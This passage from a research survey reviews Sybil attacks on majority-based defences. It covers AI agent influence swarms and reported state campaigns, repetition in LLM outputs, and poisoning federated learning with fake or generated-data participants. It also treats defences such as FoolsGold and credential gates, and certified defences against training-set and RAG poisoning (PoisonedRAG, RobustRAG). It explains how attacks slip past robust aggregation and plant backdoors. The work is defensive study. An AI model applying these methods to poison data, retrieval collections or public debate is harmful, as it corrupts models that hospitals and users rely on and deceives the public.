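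Schroeder and colleagues warn that experiments with small models establish only the cost of generating messages, while a campaign also needs accounts, local knowledge and people whom the audience trusts. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English because they have less data to learn from, which makes fakes in those languages easier for a native speaker to notice. The shortage of data also weakens automatic detection, so the attacker is not necessarily worse off.

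### Images and tabular records

Images can be contributions themselves, such as labelled photographs for training, or can make a fake contributor look real. An investigator may find the original of a stolen profile picture, but a generated face has no original to find. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether signs of identity, such as pictures, biography, language and regional references, agree with each other.

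An attacker who fakes tabular records, such as hospital admissions, by filling in each column separately will soon produce implausible combinations, such as a man recorded as pregnant. A generative model trained on real records can learn which values occur together and sample new rows that follow those patterns. The attacker still needs some real records to train the model, and the new rows contain no more information about real patients than those records did.

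The attacker also has to make the fifty fake hospitals differ from each other, because real hospitals treat different populations and record things in different ways. If all fifty sets of records come from one generator with the same settings, they will share its errors, such as too few patients with rare diseases, and will look like fifty samples from one hospital. Olejnik's results concern short English texts, so we can't tell from them how well an attacker could create these differences.

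### Malicious AI swarms

The fully automated form of this process has a name, which comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a paper that appeared in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents, meaning programs that can plan and carry out tasks, with five properties:

- The agents have lasting identities and memories.
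- They pursue shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt as people and platforms respond.
- They need very little human supervision.
- They can work across several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated fixed messages on a schedule, and detectors caught them because their activity was too similar to be independent. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst argue that searching for copied text no longer works now that a model can write every post from scratch. More broadly, they worry that a crowd's judgements stop being independent when one operator can speak as thousands of its members.

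In October 2026 Schroeder and colleagues divided AI-enabled campaigns into four levels. At the first level, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, people direct many accounts with distinct personas. At the third, agents respond to engagement and coordinate with less supervision. At the fourth, which the researchers consider speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. A large volume of generated posts is not by itself a swarm.

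The distinction matters a great deal for policing social media, but less for majority-based defences. A fake ballot counts the same whether it was cast by an autonomous agent or an employee using a chatbot. The second level is enough to overcome an honest majority if the operator has enough accounts.

### What a simulator can run

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network in which language models play both the public and the operators trying to influence it. A campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the result. The main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operator accounts, and one further run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operator accounts. A language model generated all the operators' posts.

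The researchers ran each experiment 13 times with the operators and 13 times without them. In one experiment, the operators tried to reduce trust in public institutions. On a scale from 0 to 10, this trust fell by 0.336 points more with the operators than without them. In another, they tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, which rose by an extra 0.130 and 0.132 points.

These numbers depend on a rule the researchers chose beforehand. When a civilian sees a relevant post, the civilian's score moves by the product of the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in the source and several other factors. The same language model wrote the posts, chose the civilians' actions and judged how persuasive each post was. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real persuasion. The large run does show that current software can run 10,000 coordinated fake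 accounts inside a simulator, where accounts are free and nobody tries to remove them.

In both set-ups the operators held one account in eleven, or about 9%. That is far short of a majority, but it is exactly enough to cancel the honest voters' average lead on a question that each of them answers correctly with probability 0.55.

### What operators have deployed

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported on influence campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts, according to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, which carried the story. Investigators traced some of the campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. According to News' summary of the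 report, *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), US officials and researchers described the campaigns as relatively crude, but among the first in which agents did almost all the work.

The best-documented case involves IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. A co-founder said it bought about 10,000 accounts and had agents run about 1,000 of them, with the model choosing the topics and texts, according to Ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*. The company called this a defensive research experiment. Meta said its automated systems had removed most of the accounts. According to Okaz's *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟*, the co-founder also said the accounts had limited success in engaging users. Some accounts supported Israel's prime minister and others opposed him, which may stir up an argument but would achieve little in a vote.

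A month later, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. The two claims are compatible. Agents that open accounts and write posts unaided have replaced a lot of human labour, but the news reports give much less detail on whether the agents remembered past conversations or changed tactics in response to what worked. The record is also biased, since it omits campaigns that nobody detected.

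Schroeder and colleagues expect hybrid campaigns to come first, in which models supply volume and translation while people supply judgement, local knowledge and established accounts. In one version, real people post variations on centrally generated text under their own names. These people are not Sybils, so they would all pass a check that each account belongs to a different person. But if fifty of them post versions of one claim, their posts still have only one evidence root.

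### Whether the campaigns change minds

Fluent fakes do not necessarily persuade anyone. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large human-operated campaign on Twitter in 2016. The *Science* paper cites a finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but questions whether these campaigns affect public opinion.

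*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations, in which leading models shifted people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli found no evidence of similar persuasion outside such studies. One likely reason is that study participants have agreed to a conversation, whereas people scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's post.

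Jackson and Hendrix (2026) observe in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, so changing minds may not be the aim. They were introducing work by researchers at Clemson University, who tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches.

Majority-based defences are vulnerable even if the sceptics are right about persuasion. A fake hospital does not have to convince the other hospitals, and a fake rating counts towards the average even if nobody reads its review. The attacker has to get enough fakes past the admission rules. The weak evidence on public opinion is therefore reassuring about elections, but it has little bearing on defences that use medians or votes.

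### How similar the outputs are

The main technical limit on producing many different fake contributions is that language models tend to repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8, although the settings encouraged variety. Using several models added less variety than one might expect. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

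In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that addressed the same request with different ideas.

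| Answers compared | Similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.1 to 0.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas | Median 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | Averages from 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, same model | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases | Jiang and colleagues |

Much of the apparent sameness disappears with the fairer comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, so a near-duplicate filter set at 0.8 would remove many contributions that make different points. Some sameness remains, since the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

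Repetition is easier to see by counting ideas than from these scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Two answers picked at random would both use the river about 65% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so other subjects would show less repetition.

This helps defenders because fakes that differ in wording may still share an unusual number of ideas. Suppose that 50 supposedly unrelated people each submit a metaphor for time, and 40 compare it to a river. If half of human writers would choose a river, the chance of 40 or more doing so independently is about 1 in 80,000, but if 80% would, the defender should expect 40. Neither group of researchers collected human answers to the same requests, so the strength of this signal is unknown.

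An attacker can also make the generated texts less similar by changing the prompt, for example by giving each account its own persona. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. Honest contributors may also submit similar texts, because many of them now write with the same few models. Two people who ask a chatbot to polish their reviews of real stays may end up with similar wording.

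Similarity between fakes helps detect them only if the defence treats it as suspicious. Krum instead adopts the update closest to its neighbours. If fifty fake hospitals train on records from one generator, their updates may cluster more tightly than those of real hospitals with different patients, and Krum would then favour the fakes.

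## Fake participants in federated learning

Suppose an attacker has registered several fake hospitals in a federation of ten real ones. In every round, each fake receives the current model, as the real hospitals do, and returns an update. The attacker may have produced this update by training on mislabelled or invented records, or with a formula that uses no records. The server combines the real and fake updates, so the real hospitals start the next round from a model that the fakes have already altered, and their training undoes some of the damage.

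### How identities become influence

Standard federated averaging weights each update by the number of records its sender claims to have used. This makes sense when participants are honest, because an update from a large hospital is based on more evidence. When Tertulino and colleagues divided 546,028 admissions among ten simulated hospitals, the largest hospital in one of the splits had 105,576 and the smallest had 8,653. But the server has no access to the records, so it cannot check the claims. A single fake participant that claimed as many records as the ten hospitals combined would receive half of the total weight, and ten fakes that each claimed the average number would together receive the same share.

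A cap on claimed size would stop the first of these attacks but not the second. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum ignore claimed sizes and count every participant once, so an attacker needs many identities to defeat them. Tertulino and colleagues had all their fakes claim the average size and did not test exaggerated claims.

Plain averaging fails with only a few fake participants. When the fakes all sent the same random vector, two of them reduced the model's AUC from about 0.87 to 0.83, and five reduced it to 0.57, close to random guessing.

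### Fakes without data

Cao and Gong (2022) showed in *MPAF* that fakes can do serious damage under robust rules even if the attacker has no data. The attacker picks a useless model, such as one with random parameters. In every round, each fake sends the difference between that model and the current global model, multiplied by a large number. These fakes are clowns in Fung and colleagues' terms. Their updates come from a simple formula, with no generative model or optimiser.

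In one test, 1,000 genuine participants trained a model to classify shoppers by their purchases. The server used a trimmed mean that removed as many values from each end as there were fake participants. A hundred fakes reduced the model's accuracy by 32%, and 250 reduced it by 49%. With 100 fakes, two simpler attacks, random noise and reversing the model's latest change, reduced it by at most 4%.

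The trimmed mean fails here because it removes honest values along with the fakes. If all 100 fakes lie above the honest values for some parameter, the server discards them and the 100 lowest honest values. The average of the remaining 900 is too high, by about a fifth of a standard deviation if the honest values follow a bell curve. The MPAF fakes always pull towards the same useless model, so these shifts add up over many rounds, whereas shifts from random noise vary in direction and largely cancel out.

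Cao and Gong also tested norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a set limit. In a test on clothing images, a trimmed mean combined with clipping reached an accuracy of at most 0.68 under attack, compared with 0.85 without an attack. A tighter limit shrinks fake updates further, but it also shrinks honest ones, so the model learns less.

Researchers disagree about how often an attacker could get this many fakes into a real system. One argument is that large deployed systems are already safe, because an attacker who has to hijack real devices might control only 0.01% of them. Cao and Gong replied that fakes are much cheaper, since one computer can imitate many phones. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept this for applications built on poorly protected third-party software, but not for systems such as Google's keyboard or Apple's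 Siri, which have protections against mass fake accounts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether fakes can get in, since a trimmed mean won't keep the model safe if 100 of them can join 1,000 genuine participants.

### Synthetic training data

An attacker with some data can do better than MPAF, and a generative model can turn a little data into much more. PoisonGAN, an early example from around 2020, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates examples and a second evaluates them. A malicious participant used the global model as the second network, generated examples resembling other participants' data, gave them false labels and trained on them. This provided data, but the attacker still needed another way to get identities.

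Mozaffari and colleagues combined generated data with fake identities. Their attacker hijacks a few real participants, collects their data and uses it to train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The attacker then gives each fake participant its own set of generated images and trains on some of these sets to estimate what honest updates look like. Finally, an optimiser produces the updates that the fake participants send, searching for those that do as much damage as the aggregation rule will allow.

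In the main test, 1,000 participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the median was the aggregation rule and about a fifth of all participants were malicious. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Attacker's data | Real participants hijacked | Fakes added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MPAF) | 0 | 251 | 32.8% |
| Generated | 1 | 249 | 13.3% |
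| Generated | 3 | 247 | 11.7% |
| Generated | 5 | 244 | 11.5% |
| Real | 200 | 0 | 10.6% |

Hijacking one participant and adding 249 fakes did almost as much damage as hijacking 200 participants. Mozaffari and colleagues estimate that it would also cost about an eightieth as much, though that depends on prices they assumed. These attackers did not need a majority. The server sampled 25 participants per round, and with a fifth of all participants malicious, they would outnumber the honest ones in a sample less than once, on average, in the 2,000 rounds of training.

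The diffusion model may have contributed less than the table suggests. The single hijacked participant had only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. Mozaffari and colleagues noticed that the diffusion model had memorised the aeroplane and added some randomness to it. The attack still reduced accuracy to 13.3%, so a rough estimate of the honest updates was apparently enough. The comparison with MPAF also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two attacks use different formulas too.

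*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that gave Sybils artificial data without using a generative model. In its tests, 20 of 50 participants were malicious and each of them ran five Sybils, so there were 100 Sybils and 30 honest participants. In the test with handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the model to read every 1 as a 7. The malicious participants first trained a target model that made this mistake. They then took real, correctly labelled pictures of 7s and used an optimiser to alter the pixels until training on the pictures would push the global model towards the target, a technique called gradient matching. A check for wrong labels would find nothing, but a person might notice the altered pictures because the attack did not limit the size of the changes.

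With data spread very unevenly among participants, the final model put 92% of the targeted digits in the attacker's chosen class, and the figures were 80% for pictures of clothing and 64% for photographs. However, Zhu and colleagues tested the attack only against an average weighted by dataset size, not a robust rule, so it is unsurprising that 100 Sybils succeeded. More informatively, they found that adding malicious participants helped the attacker faster than giving each one more Sybils, because new participants brought real data for building the target model. This fits Fung and colleagues' point that extra Sybils add influence but no information.

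### FoolsGold

The median and Krum treat agreement as a sign of honesty. FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues designed, treats too much agreement as a sign of a Sybil. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each participant has sent since training began.
2. It compares every pair of totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
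3. It reduces some of these similarities to protect honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil. If participant A's closest match is less similar than B's closest match, the server multiplies A's similarity to B by the ratio of the two. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
4. It gives each participant a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
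5. It pushes the weights towards the extremes. With the standard setting, anything below about 0.38 becomes 0 and anything above about 0.62 becomes 1.
6. It multiplies each participant's new update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

The server compares the directions of updates because a Sybil can easily change the length of its update without changing the direction. It uses totals across rounds because training is noisy, and two Sybils with the same goal may look different in any single round.

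For example, suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. Hospital A has a similarity of 0.7 to each Sybil, and Hospital B has a similarity of 0.1 to everyone. Pardoning reduces A's similarity to the Sybils from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7/0.95, or about 0.52. The weights after the fourth step are 0.05 for each Sybil, 0.49 for A and 1 for B. The fifth step changes them to 0 for the Sybils, 0.46 for A and 1 for B. Without pardoning, A's weight would also have been 0.

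The fifth step matters when there are many Sybils. If 990 Sybils each kept a weight of 0.05, their combined weight would be almost 50, while ten honest participants could have at most 10. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits with 990 Sybils and ten honest participants. It stopped the attack, but the attack succeeded when they removed the fifth step.

In their other tests with digits, each of the ten honest participants held pictures of a single digit, and the Sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. Only one honest participant therefore held 1s, and plain averaging began to fail once there was more than one Sybil. An honest majority is little help when only one honest participant has examples of the targeted class. The median, the trimmed mean and a version of Krum also failed as the number of Sybils grew, while FoolsGold still worked with nine. FoolsGold did worst against a lone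 attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. Combining it with the version of Krum stopped both kinds of attack.

Fung and colleagues then varied the participants' data. The Sybils' data ranged from entirely poisoned to 90% ordinary pictures, and the honest participants' data ranged from completely separate to fully overlapping. In every combination, the attack succeeded on no more than about 1% of the targeted images. The Sybils in these tests used real images with false labels.

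Manipulating the updates directly worked better. Pairs of Sybils could add disturbances that made their updates look different but cancelled out when the server added the updates together. This attack defeated FoolsGold when the server compared all the parameters, but failed when it compared only the tenth that mattered most to the model's output, because the attacker had put the disturbances in parameters that hardly mattered. Comparing only a hundredth of the parameters made honest participants look like colluders. In another attack, the Sybils tracked how similar their updates were and sent poisoned ones only when the similarity was low. This reduced each Sybil's influence, but Fung and colleagues accepted that enough Sybils could still succeed.

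FoolsGold also cannot be used with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only the sum of participants' updates, because the server has to see each update individually. And a Sybil can escape its record of past updates by leaving and returning under a new name.

### Ten hospitals against different kinds of Sybil

Tertulino and colleagues compared FoolsGold with the majority-based rules on a more realistic task. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records with patients' identities removed, in which 2.2% of admissions ended in death. Their model predicted death from seven variables, including age, type of insurance and number of diagnoses. They split the records among ten simulated hospitals, whose death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5% in one of the splits.

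Some Sybils all sent the same random vector, others each added their own noise to a shared random vector, and the rest trained on real records with swapped labels. None of them used a generative model. The table gives the AUC after 50 rounds with ten Sybils alongside the ten hospitals.

| Defence | Identical vectors | A little noise added | Much noise added | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
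| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Krum | Below 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | Failed | 0.892 |

Krum failed when the Sybils sent identical vectors, because these formed the tightest cluster. Even a little noise spread the Sybils' vectors so far apart that Krum chose an honest update instead. The median improved only with much more noise, when the Sybils' noise began to cancel out, and even then it recovered only partly.

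FoolsGold had the opposite weakness. With a lot of noise added, the Sybils resembled each other less than the real hospitals did, because the hospitals were all learning the same medical patterns. FoolsGold therefore cut the real hospitals' weight. Five noisy Sybils started with about a third of the total weight and had all of it by the 26th round, and the AUC fell to 0.464. So FoolsGold can fail when the Sybils are a minority, even though it withstood a 60% majority of identical ones.

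None of the noise levels that Tertulino and colleagues tested defeated every rule. This gives some protection if the attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses, but an attacker who does know can choose the noise level to suit it. Swapped labels defeated the median and Krum without tuning, but not FoolsGold.

How well norm clipping worked also depended on the type of fake. With clipping, the model scored 0.880 against ten identical random vectors, which were far longer than honest updates. It scored only 0.202 against ten Sybils with swapped labels, because their updates came from normal training and so had a normal length.

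### The credential gate

Tertulino and colleagues' own defence verifies who sends the updates, without examining what they contain. A trusted body, such as a medical licensing board, checks that each hospital exists and issues it a digital credential. In every round, the hospital records a fingerprint of its update on a shared ledger, where a program rejects anyone without a valid credential. The server then combines only the updates that match an accepted fingerprint.

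The gate rejected all 15,785 submissions that Sybils made during training. When it was used with plain averaging, the AUC was 0.873 with 5, 10 or 15 Sybils sending random vectors, almost the same as without an attack. This result was certain if the software worked, because the Sybils had no credentials and the experiment assumed an honest licensing body. A careless or corrupt body could let fake hospitals in. The ledger would then show which credentials it had issued but would not stop the attack.

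The gate also cannot stop a real hospital from misbehaving. In a separate test without Sybils, the largest hospitals trained on their own records with the labels swapped.

| Hospitals with swapped labels | Gate and averaging | Gate and median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.893 |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages in the middle column don't show. With one bad hospital, two of the three runs ended close to normal, at 0.886 and 0.874, while the third fell to 0.480. Large hospitals are especially dangerous under plain averaging because they have the most weight. The median gives them no extra weight, and one or two bad hospitals out of ten are well short of a majority.

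The combination of gate and median also scored 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 Sybils sending random vectors. Tertulino and colleagues recommend using both, and their results support this. The gate preserves the honest majority that the median needs, and the median limits the harm from members who abuse their credentials. However, they did not test bad hospitals that coordinate or optimise their updates, and earlier experiments showed that minorities who do so can cause much more damage. They also created all ten hospitals by dividing a single hospital system's records, so real federations may vary more.

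Hospitals that trust whoever runs the server don't need the ledger, because ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils equally well at almost no cost. The ledger lets every hospital check who was admitted. It added about 1% to training time on a local machine. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assumed, a round would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network, or $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

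### Why varied data can produce similar updates

FoolsGold caught Sybils that trained on real data, even when they mixed in many ordinary examples. It gave Tertulino and colleagues' ten label-swapping Sybils less than 4% of the total weight in every round. Those Sybils started each round from the same global model as everyone else and trained towards the same wrong answers. Participants with the same goal can therefore produce similar updates even when they train on different records.

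A simple calculation shows why the similarity grows over time. Suppose each Sybil's update is the sum of a shared push towards the attacker's goal and a random part that is twice as long and changes every round. Two such updates have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 in a single round. Over 20 rounds, the shared pushes add up while the random parts partly cancel, so the similarity between the Sybils' totals rises to 0.83. Fifty differently worded sets of patient notes, or fifty random samples of invented patients, would mostly add random variation that changes from round to round.

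Permanent differences, like those between a children's hospital and a geriatric one, do not cancel out. A generative model could help an attacker create such differences without collecting thousands of real records for every fake participant. Fung and colleagues identified a trade-off: the more the fakes' updates differ, the less of each update serves the fakes' shared goal. But the noisy Sybils show that fakes only have to differ from each other more than honest participants do.

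None of these experiments tested FoolsGold against fakes trained on generated data, so it is unknown how well a generative model would manage this. The images in Mozaffari and colleagues' attack varied, but the updates sent to the server did not reflect that variety. Against the median, every malicious participant sent the same optimised update, as the MPAF fakes also do within a round. A similarity check should catch identical updates easily. Zhu and colleagues' gradient matching has a similar weakness, because every Sybil's data is designed to push the model in the same direction.

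In Mozaffari and colleagues' attack, the generated data helped the attacker estimate what honest updates look like. Such data could also help a fake participant pass checks on its data or training, as the Sybils with swapped labels passed norm clipping. But neither advantage by itself makes a thousand fakes look independent.

### Synthetic test data for the server

Defenders can use generative models too. A server with reliable test data could test each participant's model and reject those that performed badly, even if they were in the majority. Earlier defences such as FLTrust need real, clean data for this, which a server in a medical federation may not have. Two recent defences generate the data instead.

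In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025), Zafar, Teixeira and Toor train an image generator on the server using only the current global model. The generator receives random noise and a label, such as "7", and learns to produce an image that the global model classifies as a 7. The image may look meaningless to a person. The server then tests each participant's new model on these images and, in one version, rejects every model that scores below the average.

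The tests had 100 participants, up to 30% of them malicious, and the server picked ten participants per round. The malicious participants used random noise, real data with changed labels, or calculated updates. None used a generative model. The table compares the median with the filter that rejects below-average models.

| Images | Honest participants' data | Attack by 30% of participants | Median | Filter |
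|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Similar | Reversed updates | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Photographs | Similar | Reversed updates | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Photographs | Very uneven | Reversed updates | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Digits | Very uneven | Changed labels | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Clothing | Very uneven | None | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The filter works very well when honest participants have similar data. Part of its advantage over the median comes from the small number of participants sampled each round. When 30 of 100 participants are malicious, about 4% of samples of ten have a malicious majority, which would be about eight rounds out of 200. The median can fail badly in those rounds, but the filter does not rely on a majority.

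With very uneven data, the filter can be worse than no defence. On pictures of clothing, it left the model doing no better than guessing even when nobody attacked, whereas plain averaging reached an accuracy of 0.85. A participant who holds mostly shoes may honestly produce a model that does badly on shirts, and a filter based on average scores will reject it. Because the filter rejects every below-average model, it also discards honest work when participants hold similar data. With similar data and no attack, it rejected 21% of honest updates for digits and 40% for photographs, though accuracy hardly suffered. Using a fixed pass mark instead did not solve the problem, as the one tested rejected 97% of honest updates for photographs.

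The method is also circular, because the global model determines which images count as a 7, so the test measures agreement with what the federation has already learned. The model has learned nothing before training starts, and if fakes dominated the early rounds, the test will reflect their influence. Zafar and colleagues did not test a malicious majority or backdoors, and they say that attackers who adapt to the filter need further study.

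*SD-CSFL*, by Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, avoids the circularity by using test images from outside the federation. The researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 list features of each class, such as a bird's species, colours and surroundings, then turned these into descriptions that Stable Diffusion used to generate the images. The server uses the images to score how unusual each participant's update is, and sets a cut-off based on the spread of the scores. The researchers generated 14,523 images for the CIFAR-10 tests.

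The defence was tested against A3FL, an attack that uses an optimiser to plant a backdoor that survives further training. Honest participants had uneven data. With 20% of participants malicious, accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the backdoor worked less than 20% of the time. With 40% malicious, accuracy stayed above 0.5 and the backdoor worked up to 40% of the time. With 60% malicious, accuracy stayed above 0.4, but the backdoor worked up to about 60% of the time, which is a serious failure. The defence still gave some protection without an honest majority, which is possible because the images give the server information that did not come from the participants.

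Data from an outside generator helps only if it represents the task correctly. Stable Diffusion was trained on many pictures of parrots, but a general-purpose model may not capture how age, diagnoses and deaths are related in a particular group of hospitals. If it generates unrealistic patients, the server may reject the hospitals whose real patients differ most from them.

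## Generated documents in training sets and retrieval collections

Developers collect web pages to train language models and to give them material to retrieve, so a fake page can enter either collection once it is published online. Two defences apply majority voting to this material. One divides the training set, trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote of the models' outputs. The other has a language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers.

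### Voting between parts of a training set

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved how many inserted examples the first kind of vote can withstand. Their method assigns each training example to one of *k* parts with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example's content. It trains one classifier on each part, runs them all on the image to be classified and returns the most common answer. Adding an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

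Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and 620 classifiers label a picture "cat" while 380 label it "dog". Each vote that switches from cat to dog cuts the 240-vote lead by two, so 120 switches produce a tie. The method breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the guarantee covers 120 inserted examples if "cat" comes first and 119 if "dog" does. Even with a unanimous vote, the guarantee would cover only about 500 inserted examples, half the number of parts.

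An attacker who inserts 250 generated examples has exceeded the number the guarantee covers, but the answer may still be right. The guarantee is calculated for the worst case, in which every insertion reaches a different part and turns a correct vote into a vote for the runner-up. If the hash scattered the 250 examples at random, they would reach about 221 parts, of which about 137 had voted for "cat". If all 137 switched, "dog" would win by 517 to 483. In practice, one bad example among a part's many good ones will often leave its vote unchanged.

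Because the hash depends on content, 250 identical copies all go to the same part and can change only one vote. An attacker who uses a generative model to produce 250 different versions can reach hundreds of parts.

The guarantee holds for any inserted examples, whether they came from a generative model, an optimiser or random noise. Levine and Feizi calculated it from the votes, without creating any fakes. The table gives the number of insertions that at least half of the test images could provably withstand.

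| Images | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Insertions withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Splitting the training set into more parts gives more votes but leaves each classifier with less to learn from. With 3,000 parts, each digit classifier trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, yet the vote was still 93% accurate. Photographs are harder to classify, and the guarantee for them covers nine insertions in a training set of 50,000, or 0.018%. Levine and Feizi's guarantee for photographs rises to 392 changes when attackers can only change labels, because every classifier can then safely learn from all the images. That version does not protect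 against generated examples, because they add new content to the training set.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved somewhat on the earlier guarantee by reusing each example in several classifiers while still limiting its influence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this method and the earlier one are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. Larger guarantees would then have to come mainly from better learners rather than better voting. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

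All of these results are for classifiers. A large language model would be much harder to protect this way, because each of a thousand models would learn from a thousandth of the text, and all thousand would have to answer every question.

### Voting between retrieved passages

A RAG system may search millions of documents, but the model reads only the few passages that the search returns, so an attacker needs to influence only those passages. The best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, adds five false passages for each question it targets. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, note that its success rate exceeded 90% in one set-up, and that in one version a language model writes the passages.

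*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG. An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can influence how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, so a false passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG then takes a majority vote. Suppose a search returns ten passages, one of them fake, and seven of the nine honest passages lead to "Everest" and two to "K2". The fake can add only one vote to "K2", which trails by five. In general, fakes cannot change the result if the honest passages favour one answer by more votes than there are fakes.

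Written answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing but do not match. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and asks the model to answer again using only the frequent keywords. Another version combines the model's next-word predictions across passages. Each passage's predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no single passage can dominate the total.

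For some questions, RobustRAG can certify that its answer will stay correct whatever a given number of fake passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With one fake among the ten passages, Xiang and colleagues certified answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 53% to 71% of the short-answer questions correctly, so many of its correct answers had no guarantee.

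RobustRAG performed better against actual attacks than its guaranteed minimum. One PoisonedRAG passage made undefended models give the attacker's short answer 37% to 80% of the time, while models using RobustRAG gave it 3% to 15% of the time. These tests used two 7-billion-parameter models that are now old, with 100 questions from each dataset.

The guarantee requires the honest passages that contain the answer to outnumber the fakes, so three fakes can defeat it if only two of the other seven passages contain the answer. When five of the ten passages were fake, the share of certified answers fell to zero, because five honest passages can give an answer a lead of at most five, and the lead has to exceed the number of fakes.

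If most of the passages are fake and agree with each other, generating a separate answer from each passage no longer helps, because the attacker's answer wins the majority vote. The keyword version is slightly more robust. With its standard settings, a word that appears in two of ten answers stays on the list, so two honest passages can keep "Everest" on it. But the final prompt lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts, so the model has to choose between "Everest" and the attacker's answer with no information about how many passages supported each.

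### Six passages for one false answer

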